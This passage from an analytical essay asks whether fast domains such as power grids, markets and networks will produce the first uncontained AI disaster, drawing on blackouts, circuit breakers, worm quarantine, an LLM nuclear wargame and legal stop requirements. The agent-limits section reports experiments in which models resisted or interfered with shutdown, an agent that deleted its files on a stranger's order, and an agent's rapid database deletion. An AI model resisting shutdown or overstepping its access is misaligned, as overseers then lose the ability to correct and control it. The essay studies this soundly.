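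Automatic devices reacted fast enough but couldn't bring the voltage down. They are designed to cut off some customers when the grid's frequency falls, which happens when there is too little generation. The frequency fell far enough to trigger all six steps of this defence in about a second and a half. Cutting off customers helps with a shortage of power, but it can raise voltage because the lines then carry less power.

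The generators' protection systems spread the blackout, but they probably also made it easier to reverse by preventing damage to the machines. They did not always work as intended, since ENTSO-E found that many of their settings did not follow the rules or did not suit the grid's needs.

### Getting the power back

Restoring a grid is slow because most power stations need electricity to start. Spain used hydroelectric plants that could start on their own, along with power from France and Morocco. The first line from France was working again at 12:44, 11 minutes after the collapse, according to ENTSO-E (2025). Portugal's two self-starting plants failed to start at first and succeeded only at 16:11 and 17:26. The country's transmission grid was back at 00:22 the next day, and Spain's at about 04:00. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reports that it had restored 99.95% of demand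 by 07:00.

In the 2003 blackout, some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. The Task Force cites estimates of $4–10 billion for the total cost in the United States.

Much of the harm from a blackout builds up while the power is off. If the Iberian cascade had taken ten minutes to end in the same collapse, the day without power would have done as much harm. The cascade's speed mattered mainly because it left operators so little chance to prevent the collapse. After that, the total harm depended on how quickly they could restart the grid.

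AI caused neither blackout. The computer failures in Ohio involved ordinary software, and the Iberian inquiries attributed that blackout to a combination of weaknesses in the grid's voltage control. The two cases still test the claim that fast domains will fail first, because that claim depends on timing rather than on what sets off the failure. If an AI system had disconnected the same generators in Spain, operators would have had the same 21 seconds.

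The evidence supports part of the claim. The 2003 and 2025 grid failures both spread faster than people could stop them, and both could reasonably count as disasters under the OECD's loose definition. But people restored most of what had failed within days. Recovery from an attack might take longer, because an AI agent or a person using one could try to damage equipment or obstruct the engineers, which nobody was doing in 2003 or 2025.

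### The flash war argument

Weapons could combine the speed of a market crash with harm that nobody can undo. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, calls this danger "flash war" in *Army of None* (2018).

Rival armed forces have a reason to automate their weapons and computer defences, because a side that waits for a person to approve each response may lose to one that doesn't. Each side also keeps its programs secret, so nobody can test how they will react to each other. If one system malfunctions or mistakes a patrol for an attack and fires, the other side's systems could fire back, and the exchange could grow before any leader has decided to fight.

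The 2010 flash crash is a partly useful comparison, because competing firms' programs were also reacting to one another. But one exchange could halt all trading in the E-mini, and no organisation can halt two armies. A ceasefire needs both sides to agree, and each may fear that the other will use the pause to prepare a stronger attack. Exchanges could also cancel trades after the market closed, but an air strike can't be undone. A falling price eventually attracts buyers, who help to end the fall, whereas an attack gives the other side a reason to hit back.

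War has some limits on escalation that markets lack. Missiles and drones take time to reach their targets, and armies run out of them. Leaders can also decide that a clash between machines isn't worth a war. In June 2019 Iran shot down an uncrewed American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike at a late stage. People made the decisions on both sides, so the case is evidence that leaders can step back after an incident, but it doesn't show that they could interrupt one at machine speed.

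No flash war has happened, and Scharre's argument rests largely on analogy. But highly automated weapons have killed people by mistake. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three crew. The shootdowns were fast and irreversible, but they did not lead to escalation because the victims were on the same side as the missile crews. A similar mistake between enemies would be far more dangerous, and would test Scharre's argument better.

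### Language models as nuclear leaders

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes an exercise at King's College London in which language models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. One country had better technology and the other stronger conventional forces. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

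On every turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from that intention. Both models acted at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the actions without numbers, but Payne gave each action a score of up to 1,000.

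Sometimes a random "accident" replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one. Only that model was told the change was unintended. This imitates real crises, in which a government may be unable to convince its enemy that an attack was a mistake.

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes with smaller nuclear weapons on the battlefield. In 16, at least one side reached the level of threatening a strategic attack, a nuclear strike on the enemy's homeland. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed down only 25% of the time.

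The 20 games may include some in which no model fired a nuclear weapon. Payne counted every action that scored 450 or more as crossing the threshold for tactical use, and a threat of strategic attack scores 850. A model that went straight from conventional fighting to such a threat would therefore count.

All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but both times it had chosen a less extreme action, which the accident rule raised to the maximum. Some of Payne's footnotes describe these as GPT-5.2's own choices, but the main text makes clear that they were not. *AI Can Chart a Course to Disaster Faster Than Humans Can Notice* (Peiris, 2026), an essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reports the two wars without mentioning the accident rule, which makes GPT-5.2 look more reckless than it was.

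GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive in games with a deadline. In open-ended games, it lost to both rivals every time, and its highest action typically scored 175, a level of nuclear posturing. In games with a fixed last turn, its highest action typically scored 900, and it won 75% of the games. Payne concludes that a model can seem restrained in one setting and become aggressive in another. But each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, such as a threat to the regime's survival, so he could not fully separate the effects of the deadline and the story.

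The exercise measured the models' choices, but turns had no fixed length and deadlines were counted in turns, so it did not measure whether AI systems would escalate too fast for people to intervene. Nobody was hurt, and the models had no country of their own at risk. Every game also ended with a winner, even after nuclear strikes, which real leaders could not count on. No people played the same games for comparison, though Payne cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis.

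Peiris argues more broadly that safety rules judge each action separately and miss where a series of acceptable actions is leading. This fairly describes gradual escalation, but the games are an odd example of individually harmless steps, since some were nuclear strikes. She also needs evidence from outside the games to support the speed claimed in her title.

### Minutes to decide

A missile launched from Russia would take about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast could take much less. In that time, the military would have to detect the launch, check it and brief the president, who would have to order a launch early enough for American missiles to leave before they were destroyed. Published estimates of the time the president would have to decide are often about ten minutes or less. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have had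 six minutes.

Six minutes is more than 17 times as long as Spanish operators had between the first large loss and the mass disconnection. It is still very little time to judge whether a warning is real, and a mistaken launch could not be undone.

The main objection to applying the flash war argument to nuclear weapons is that governments deliberately keep human approval over their use. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States promised to keep a person involved in all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people should control the decision. Payne also stresses that nobody proposes letting language models make that decision.

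Human approval is slow, but in a false alarm the delay is useful. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported several incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, could question the report, and no Soviet missiles would launch if he did nothing. He judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles, and he was right. If he had passed the warning on as genuine, his superiors would still have had to decide on a response, so he was probably not the only safeguard against war.

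A person's approval protects less if they have only a few minutes and rely on an AI system's account of what is happening. Payne notes that defence ministries are already exploring AI for analysis and crisis planning, and that GPT-5.2 was most aggressive under a deadline. Governments may also be tempted to give up some control. Payne cites research by Schwartz and Horowitz, who found that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less power to stop them from being carried out.

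The promises of human approval also apply only to nuclear weapons. Air defences and computer networks can already respond automatically, so a president might have to decide on a nuclear launch during a conventional war that machines had started minutes earlier.

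## Stops that act without a person

Armed forces automate some weapons because people react too slowly, and exchanges, network operators and AI developers automate stops for the same reason. People still have to diagnose the danger and decide how to respond, but they can do this in advance by choosing what to measure, what limit to set and what happens when it is reached. During a failure, the response then takes only as long as the machine needs to measure and act.

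A stop button doesn't shorten the response in this way, because somebody has to press it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how to halt dangerous systems, describes an accident on 27 February 2026 at a station near Boston. A man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his clothing caught in the steps. Passengers went past for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked button beside them, until an employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later.

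Automatic stops make two kinds of error. A false alarm halts something harmless, and a miss lets something harmful continue. A more sensitive threshold produces more false alarms and fewer misses, so the cost of any setting is

(false alarms × cost of each) + (misses × cost of each).

Better detection reduces the number of errors. If a stop is short and easy to undo, each false alarm does less harm, so designers can choose a more sensitive threshold.

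### Halting a whole market

After American shares fell 22.6% on 19 October 1987, the exchanges agreed to halt all trading whenever prices dropped too far in a day. These halts are called market-wide circuit breakers. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by the exchanges, FINRA and industry advisers, shows that the threshold has been too high at some times and too low at others.

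In 1988 the threshold for halting trading was a fall of 250 points in the Dow Jones index, then about 12%. By October 1997 it was 350 points, but share prices had risen so much that this was a fall of only 4.5%. The market had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945, and the SEC's staff concluded that the halt on 27 October was not justified. The exchanges then raised the lowest threshold to 10%. The flash crash of 2010, when the Dow fell about 9%, didn't reach it, and the 10% halt didn't apply after 2:30 p.m. anyway.

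Since 2012, the thresholds for halting US stock trading have been falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close. A computer system checks the index every second. At 7% it alerts the exchanges, which halt more than 9,000 shares and funds for 15 minutes and then reopen them. The same happens at 13%, and at 20% trading ends for the day.

The 7% halt came into use four times in March 2020, as investors reacted to COVID-19.

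| Date | Time of halt (New York) | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 | −9.8% | −5.2% |

Prices fell further after every halt, but never as far as 13%. All the shares in the index reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and their second-to-second price swings settled at the level of other days in that turbulent period. The Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. But its members were judging their own system, and the market might have settled without a halt. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* used records of individual trades and found larger price swings and wider gaps between buying and selling prices just after reopening. It also found more buying of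 the shares that had fallen most, and concluded that the halts helped overall.

Part of the system was also manual. The exchange that runs the E-mini futures had no direct link to the alert, so its staff waited for word on a conference call and halted the futures by hand, about a minute after each breach. Traders exchanged roughly 4,400 contracts during those delays.

Trading halts are better at interrupting a cascade of selling than at preventing a fall caused by bad news. South Korea's exchange had halted its main market only six times before 2026. By late July 2026 it had halted it about eight more times, according to *How The KOSPI Index Fell off a Cliff* (2026) from NISM, an Indian training institute for securities markets. Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026) reports that a fall of more than 8% lasting over a minute stops trading for 20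 minutes. The index still lost close to 27% within weeks of its June peak. On 29 July investors were selling shares in chipmakers because they doubted that heavy spending on AI would pay off, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). Investors who now think a company is worth less will still sell when trading resumes.

### Whether traders rush to sell before a halt

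A halt could also cause the fall it is meant to interrupt. Traders who expect the market to close have a reason to sell before they get locked in, and their selling brings the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect.

China's experience in January 2016 looks like an example. New rules stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% move in an index of 300 large companies, and for the rest of the day after a 7% move. SHINE's *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?* gives the times. On 4 January the first halt began at 1:12 p.m., and the market closed for the day at 1:33 p.m., about six minutes after trading had resumed. On 7 January the first halt came at about 9:42 a.m., and the index reached the 7% limit one minute after trading resumed, according to DW. The regulator withdrew the rules that night. According to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016),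 its spokesman said the mechanism had not been the main reason for the slump but had done more harm than good.

China's two thresholds were only two percentage points apart, and reaching the second stopped trading until the next day, so anyone who wanted to sell after the first halt had good reason to hurry. The American halts of 1997 had the same weakness, and the Working Group reports a view that they may have added to the selling.

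Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, found a magnet effect in a mathematical model of a market and report that trading data support it. Prices swing much more as they approach the threshold, which makes a halt more likely. The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body, found the opposite in data from March 2020, when traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts. The Working Group also saw no magnet effect, partly because the index fell 6.07% on 11 March without reaching the 7% threshold, and 12.18% on 16 March without reaching the 13% threshold. But the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices seemed to fall faster as they neared the threshold.

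March 2020 is a poor test because three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, after futures had already fallen overnight as far as their rules allowed. Researchers could therefore observe very little trading as prices approached the threshold. The evidence from China is stronger, but it concerns a design whose thresholds were too close together, so it counts more against that spacing than against halts in general.

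### Stopping one share or one firm

American exchanges also pause trading in a single share for a few minutes when its price rises or falls outside a band around its recent average. The bands replaced an earlier kind of single-share halt that regulators introduced after the 2010 crash. After the market reopened on the halt days of March 2020, most of these pauses affected shares that were rising as the market recovered.

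A kill switch cancels all of a trading firm's waiting orders and blocks new ones, either when someone presses it or automatically at a set limit. Since 2018, EU rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to have one. In 2012, Knight Capital's unwanted positions grew by about $150 million a minute on average for 45 minutes. A kill switch connected to the firm's $2 million limit would have stopped trading after about a second. However, a kill switch that acts halfway through a pair of trades meant to offset each other leaves the firm exposed to price changes.

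### Blocking machines on suspicion

Software that looks for unusual behaviour can catch a worm nobody has seen before, but it also raises many false alarms. If staff have to check each suspect machine before unblocking it, healthy machines can stay cut off for hours. *Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis under Dynamic Quarantine Defense* (Zou, Gong and Towsley, 2003) proposed blocking every suspect machine immediately and releasing it automatically a few seconds later, even if nobody has checked it. If a released machine looks suspicious again, the system blocks it again.

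Suppose the detector catches a free infected machine after 1/λ seconds on average and blocks it for D seconds. The machine then spends a share

p = λD / (1 + λD)

of its time blocked. In Zou and colleagues' simulation, a catch takes five seconds and a block lasts ten. An infected machine therefore alternates between about five seconds of freedom and ten of isolation, and p is two-thirds. The worm grows at a third of its former rate, and its doubling time triples.

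The simulated detector wrongly flags each healthy machine twice a day, blocking it for only 20 seconds in total. If staff had to release machines by hand, a company with 1,000 machines would have 2,000 false alarms a day to check.

The simulated worm resembled Slammer. According to the formulas, quarantine lengthens its doubling time from 10 to 30 seconds, so starting from ten machines, it reaches half of its targets in about six and a half minutes instead of two. That is still much too fast for staff to repair anything. The same threefold slowdown would help far more against Code Red, which doubled about every 37 minutes, if the detector caught its copies as quickly. The slowdown depends heavily on detection speed. If a catch took 50 seconds instead of five, the doubling time would rise by only a fifth.

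Quarantine can stop an outbreak if something also cleans infected machines quickly. The simulated worm dies out only if cleaning takes less than about 37 seconds per machine on average with quarantine, or about 14 seconds without it. Software might clean machines that quickly, but people could not.

Another design reduces false alarms by requiring agreement. *A Hybrid Quarantine Defense* (Porras, Briesemeister and colleagues, 2004) describes gateways between networks that share warnings with each other, and no single warning is enough to make a gateway start filtering. A gateway's alert level falls over time, so the filter eventually switches itself off. Each gateway also limits how many new machines a computer can contact, which slows the worm while the warnings spread. In simulations of 1,000 machines, the combination slowed infection more than either method did alone.

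Security companies now want AI agents to do this work. Hossein Jazi, a researcher at Fortinet, a security company that sells such defences, told the Finnish trade magazine ETN that defences must act as fast as attacking agents, while people set the limits and handle the exceptions. ETN adds that automatic countermeasures must not do more damage than the attack. They easily could if alerts are as noisy as the AI-related ones of early 2026. A system that blocked something after each of those alerts would have hit about 16 harmless targets for every real risk.

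### The CrowdStrike outage

The largest known accident with an automatic defence happened without an attack. CrowdStrike's security software runs in the core of Windows and regularly downloads new rules for spotting attacks. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 the company sent out a faulty file of these rules, and computers that loaded it crashed. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines failed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments.

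CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, after 78 minutes. This was fast for a human response, but an average of about 109,000 machines had failed each minute, more than 50 times the rate at which Code Red infected machines at its peak. The failures spread this quickly because CrowdStrike had sent the file to all its customers at once, not because the file copied itself.

Withdrawing the file did not repair the machines that had already crashed. Many crashed again each time they started, before they could download a correction. Staff had to start them in a special mode and delete the file, often by hand, one machine at a time. CrowdStrike reported that about 97% of its Windows software was running again by 25 July and about 99% by 29 July. Reaching 97% took more than 100 times as long as withdrawing the file.

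In dynamic quarantine, a mistaken block ends automatically. CrowdStrike's mistake lasted because it disabled the connection needed to deliver the correction. The company has since begun releasing such files in stages, which limits the damage from an error but also delays protection against new attacks. If the first stage had covered 1% of the machines that crashed, 85,000 would have failed before anyone could see the problem.

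### Limits on AI agents

Perez points out that an AI model only produces output, and an ordinary program turns that output into actions. People can put limits in that program, where they apply whatever the model writes. Three kinds are common:

- Permission boundaries restrict which systems and actions the agent's passwords and keys allow. They have no response time, because the forbidden action never happens. One could have prevented the nine-second deletion at PocketOS.
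- Spending limits cap how much an agent can spend. An agent that wastes $50 a minute under a $200 limit stops after four minutes, even if nobody is watching. But money is a poor measure of some harms, and deleting a database costs almost nothing.
- Shutdown ends the agent's work by revoking its keys, closing its accounts or cutting its connections.

Only shutdown deals with an agent that is already doing harm within its limits. Asking the model to stop is less reliable. Perez cites an experiment with more than 100,000 trials in artificial situations, where some models interfered with a shutdown in up to 97% of runs, even after researchers had told them to allow it. In a test with realistic, harmless situations, models misbehaved to avoid shutdown about 16% of the time. Agents can also stop when they shouldn't. One shut itself down and deleted its files because a stranger it mistook for its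 owner told it to.

Automatic monitors might give a useful warning. In one study that Perez cites, a simple monitor caught about 95% of agents' violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. If an agent takes a step every ten seconds, that gives 37 seconds of warning, enough for a program to act but rarely enough for a person.

Perez describes six scenarios in which stops fail. The last column of this table considers what an automatic stop could add.

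| Scenario | Why the stop fails | What an automatic stop could do |
|---|---|---|
| An agent sells off a portfolio | It acts before the owner can read the confirmations | Block large sales in advance |
| An agent lets an oven overheat while only a child is present | The child has no account, and there is no button | Cut the power at a set temperature |
| An agent diverts power from plants that supply drinking water | Stopping the agent doesn't restart the plants | Little, once the plants are down |
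| A system with its own goal uses a powerful model to cause a catastrophe | Proof is scarce, and the system may resist | Help only if the system can't control it |
| An assistant drifts from its task in small steps | No single step justifies a stop | Measure the total instead of each step |
| A pilot continues an unsafe landing approach | Pilots abandon only about 3% of such approaches | Warn the pilot or take over, with risks of its own |

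Perez also had two language models from rival companies independently classify about 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, and kept 1,213 for analysis. Nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of those. In cases of deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, someone usually had the practical means to intervene but no clear legal authority. In cases involving vehicles, robots and agents, the technical means to intervene were mostly missing.

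The database collects harms that happened, so it leaves out cases where a stop worked early enough to prevent harm. The 80% figure is therefore not a failure rate for stops. The difference between kinds of harm is more informative, since it suggests that new legal powers would help little with agents unless developers also build a working stop.

### Legal duties to provide a stop

The EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. "High-risk" covers listed uses, such as hiring and credit decisions, and AI in products such as machinery and medical devices. A general coding agent would usually not count as high-risk. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed it. According to the National Law Review, it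 will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Reaching a safe state matters because an abrupt stop can be dangerous. Perez compares AI agents with chemical plants, where cutting the power at the wrong moment can cause the chemical release that operators want to prevent. They therefore shut a plant down in a fixed order. An agent that stops halfway may likewise leave behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent to other systems, and someone has to cancel each of them.

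The Act requires developers to build the stop and organisations that use the system to arrange human oversight. According to Perez, it doesn't specify who may order a halt, on what evidence, or what must happen before the system restarts. The EU's rules for trading firms are more exact, since they require a firm to be able to cancel all its waiting orders immediately. Perez reviewed 40 laws, policies and company frameworks on AI from several countries and found binding requirements for a stop in only seven. No American law specific to AI gives anyone the power to halt a running system.

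The US government nevertheless forced a halt on 12 June 2026, when it used export controls to order Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, citing national security. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It disputed the order, arguing that the weakness that had prompted it was narrow and already known. Anthropic restored access in stages. It trained a filter against the weakness and then made Fable 5 available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order. No published rule had specified what Anthropic had to do to restore access.

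## The argument that the fastest domains will fail first

Automatic stops complicate the claim that fast domains will produce the first uncontained AI disaster, because they are most common in those domains. In full, the claim has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Harm goes uncontained when it grows faster than people can respond to it.
2. Harm grows fastest in software and financial markets.
3. AI systems already act in software and markets, with few checks.
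4. The first uncontained AI disaster will therefore happen in software or markets.

*Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, a wiki page by the research group AI Impacts, defends a general version of the first premise. It argues that people need time to notice problems, understand them and choose a response. If AI makes events too fast for that, people will have almost no influence over the outcome, and a future that nobody steers is likely to be bad. The page compares this to stopping a car, which travels some distance before the driver reacts, so even perfect brakes can't prevent every crash.

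AI Impacts lists four things that could speed up: the tasks AI systems take over from people, the development of new AI systems, the development of other technologies such as weapons, and changes in society. Only the first could plausibly produce harm that doubles in seconds. The other three take months or years, so someone could worry about them and still expect the first disaster to be slow. AI Impacts is concerned with humanity's survival and doesn't predict which domain will fail first.

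### Who expects which domain to fail first

In 2013, Gizmodo's *How Much Longer Before Our First AI Catastrophe?* argued that the main worry was less an AI system's power than "the speed at which it will inflict the damage". Its examples included the 2010 flash crash and the 1988 Morris worm, which a Cornell student released to measure the size of the internet and which disrupted thousands of computers for days. Gizmodo expected the world to be vulnerable to an AI catastrophe by the 2040s but thought people would contain the first one, though "just barely", so the article supports only part of the claim.

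Markets are still a popular candidate for the first AI failure. In the *Spectator* article *Where will AI strike first?*, Thomas (2026) writes that many pessimists, none of whom he names, consider a market meltdown the most likely. He imagines trading systems that have learned from the same data all selling after an ambiguous headline, much as Wang and Saxena's simulated agents did. He himself expects a slower failure, in which the film, television and video game industries collapse, probably before 2030. His reason is that AI can make for a few hundred dollars what used to cost millions. That collapse would ruin many people, but it would have no clear trigger and no switch to stop it.

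More people name cyberattacks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Axios (2026) in April that the two most immediate threats were cyberattacks and biological attacks, and that a world-shaking cyberattack within the year was "totally possible". Big Technology's *Why Are We All Just Waiting For The Inevitable AI-Driven Catastrophe* calls cybersecurity "by far the most concerning area" but notes that no attack has yet brought down a cornerstone institution. OpenAI and more than 100 companies have warned of a surge in AI-powered attacks, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI, 100+ companies warn of coming surge in AI-powered cyberattacks*.

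Most of these people don't base their prediction on speed. Big Technology's reason is that hackers now have powerful coding tools, and one group used several companies' models to attack more than 400 financial targets in Latin America. Andrew Rubin, who runs the security company Illumio, does cite speed. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that, after the attack on Hugging Face, he said organisations no longer had time to detect, investigate and respond before the damage was done.

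Axios asked seven former senior officials and security experts what a major AI-enabled cyberattack would look like (*The Big One*, 2026). Several pointed to water and electricity supplies. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, suggested that a state that had already broken into such systems might cause an outage by accident if it lost control of an AI agent. The experts tended to think accidental escalation was at least as likely as a deliberate attack, partly because states fear US retaliation.

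Some people expect biology to fail first, too. OpenAI gave a model its "high" risk rating for biology in July 2025, five months before it warned that coming models were likely to reach the same level in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). But the rating describes what a model could help someone do, and turning that help into a disaster is harder in biology than in cybersecurity. The Straits Times' *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* cites a 2025 report by the research organisation RAND, which found that making a working biological weapon still takes specialised expertise and laboratory skill, whereas many steps of a cyberattack already run automatically. In an attack that compromised about 400 million records at nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February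 2026, the attacker gave chatbots tasks and left them to work out the steps.

War is a third possibility. According to Big Technology, armed American troops nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's inaccurate output, and the military called off the operation at the last second. RAND concluded in 2025 that strict safeguards currently prevented AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons, but that this could change if armed forces built AI into the chain of decisions. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) reports this conclusion and the views of a sceptic, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, who works for the security company SentinelOne and sits on an OpenAI advisory council on risk. He thinks the doomsday scenarios appeal to AI companies because they help with recruitment.

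*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the largest survey on the subject, questioned 272 AI experts in three rounds in late 2025 and let them see each other's reasoning between rounds. The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments took no further measures. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. The average estimate was 21% for weapons and cyberattacks and about 13% for false information. These estimates don't settle which domain the experts expect to fail first.

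Saeri and colleagues put biological weapons, autonomous weapons and computer attacks into a single category, so the 21% covers some of the fastest harms and some of the slowest. The experts rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors across most risks, which is weak evidence that the first disaster will be digital. But they weren't asked which disaster would come first, and a sector can be very vulnerable to harms that never become disasters.

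### Nine failures compared

This table compares cases from different domains. "Est." marks a rough estimate, and a dash means that the quantity doesn't apply or that nobody responded in time. The third column gives the doubling time for copying, and how long the growth lasted for cascades and steady harm.

| Case | Pattern of growth | Doubling time or duration | Response time | Doublings before response | What ended the growth | Could people undo it? |
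|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, 2010 | Cascade | 13.5 minutes | 13.5 minutes | – | Five-second automatic halt | Mostly |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Steady rate | 45 minutes | 45 minutes | – | Knight regained control of its router | No, it lost over $460 million |
| Slammer worm, 2003 | Copying | 8.5 seconds | Up to an hour | 16 (est.), then saturation | Congestion, then saturation | Mostly |
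| NotPetya at Maersk, 2017 | Copying | 26 seconds (est.) | Over 2 hours | 16 (est.), then saturation | Saturation | Partly |
| WannaCry worm, 2017 | Copying | 20–30 minutes (est.) | 5.5–9.5 hours | 17–18 (est.) | Registration of a web address | Partly |
| AI worm in a test network, 2026 | Copying, but slowing | 30 hours (est.) | – | – | End of the seven-day test | Yes, the machines were simulated |
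| Attack on Hugging Face, 2026 | Mostly steady rate | 4.5 days | 4.5 days (est.) | – | Hugging Face shut the agents out | Partly |
| COVID-19 in Wuhan, 2019–20 | Copying | 3.1–3.7 days (est.) | About 50 days | 14–16 (est.) | Lockdown | No |
| Iberian blackout, 2025 | Cascade | About 30 seconds | – | – | Collapse of the grid | Mostly, within 19 hours |

Only the AI worm and the attack on Hugging Face involved modern AI, so the table is evidence about timing, not how often AI causes harm. It also leaves out failures that someone stopped early.

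### Speed matters most below a threshold

One objection to the first premise is that containment depends on the ratio of response time to doubling time, not on speed alone. WannaCry and COVID-19 are good evidence for this. WannaCry infections doubled about 200 times as fast as COVID-19 infections in Wuhan, but people also stopped WannaCry about 160 times as fast, so both doubled a similar number of times before people stopped them.

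The comparison with Slammer favours the premise, since people respond faster to faster harm, but only to a point. Slammer doubled about 35,000 times as fast as the infections in Wuhan, but the response to it came only about 1,200 times as fast. In the hour it took people to respond, the worm had time for more than 400 doublings, and it needed only about 16 to run out of targets. Wuhan locked down when fewer than 1% of its people had caught the virus.

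Suppose that people need at least half an hour to respond to a new outbreak, and that a worm runs out of targets after 16 doublings. Any worm that doubles faster than about once every two minutes will then finish before they act, however well they prepare their response. For slower harms, the outcome depends on how soon people notice them and whether they are ready to respond. The half hour is an assumption, but the first premise is right in roughly this form, with speed deciding the outcome only for the fastest harms.

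### Stops and checks in fast domains

Markets have automatic stops at several levels, the best of any fast domain, yet they are where pessimists most expect the first failure. Company networks have fewer stops, and homes have almost none. The conclusion that the first disaster will be "in software or markets" therefore groups a domain that people can pause with one that they mostly can't. The argument is much stronger for networks than for share trading, and cryptocurrency is more like a network because it is also hard to pause.

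David Linthicum, a consultant interviewed for Tom's Guide's *Bill Gates warned everyone that AI could cause a billion deaths*, says that a kill switch helps only if people know when to use it, can reach it, and aren't too late. He prefers layers of protection, including limits on how fast a system can act. Automatic stops don't need a person to reach the switch, but they detect only what their designers chose to measure. For example, the fake headline in Wang and Saxena's simulation crashed the market without triggering the trading pause.

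The third premise, that AI acts in these domains with few checks, has some support. None of the 15 AI trading designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed could halt trading without waiting for the model. But Thomas's claim that AI trading systems already move most of the money on major exchanges is true only if "AI" includes programs that have traded by fixed rules for decades. Exchanges have had years to build stops for those programs.

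### Fast harm is not always easy to see

Another reply to the argument is that fast harm is easy to notice. Traders see a market crash on their screens and Slammer clogged the internet, while a virus can spread through a city for weeks before a doctor recognises it. If people notice slow harm later, slow domains could be more dangerous than they seem.

Recent attacks show that digital harm can go unnoticed too. AI agents act quickly, but copying a database leaves the original in place and disturbs nobody. Axios relays accounts of the Hugging Face attack from Bloomberg and Reuters, both based on unnamed sources. Bloomberg's sources said that the models needed only hours for work that would have taken a human hacker weeks. Reuters' sources said that the agents' hacking spree lasted days and that OpenAI noticed it only after someone had notified the FBI. The forensic evidence also suggests that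 the attack lasted days, though the main break-ins could have taken only hours of that time.

This weakens the reply, since digital harm isn't always easy to notice. But it also weakens the original argument, because people who fail to notice an attack for days would probably fail to stop a slower one too.

### Whether fast harm becomes a disaster

A harm that ends quickly is often small because it runs out of targets, and people can reverse many digital losses. Kevin Mandia, founder of the security company Mandiant, told Axios that a major attack would probably hit a few targets or one industry, because using the best weapons on everything would waste them.

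Attacks on utilities could be different. Leon Panetta, a former US defence secretary, worries that attackers could cut off electricity and disable the backup systems needed to restore it. If that kept the power off for weeks instead of hours, hospitals and water plants would run out of fuel for their generators, and many more people would die.

The answer therefore depends on how much harm counts as a disaster. NotPetya is usually estimated to have caused $10 billion in damage, a tenth of what Saeri and colleagues count as catastrophic. Under the OECD's looser definition, a long regional blackout or a worm that disabled many hospitals would probably qualify, so a digital disaster could easily come first. If a disaster means a million deaths, a pandemic or a war is a more likely cause than a worm, although an attack that kept the power off over a large area for months might also kill that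 many people.

AI-driven worms, such as the one in the Toronto experiment, are slow, which is another problem for the second premise. Its defenders can reply that people can also use AI to write ordinary worms, which are much faster. This is a good reply, but it changes the argument. The danger then comes from a person using AI as a tool, and it no longer matters whether AI acts with few checks on the networks it attacks. The result could still count as an AI disaster, because the OECD includes harm from the use of AI.

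### Whether AI speeds up defenders too

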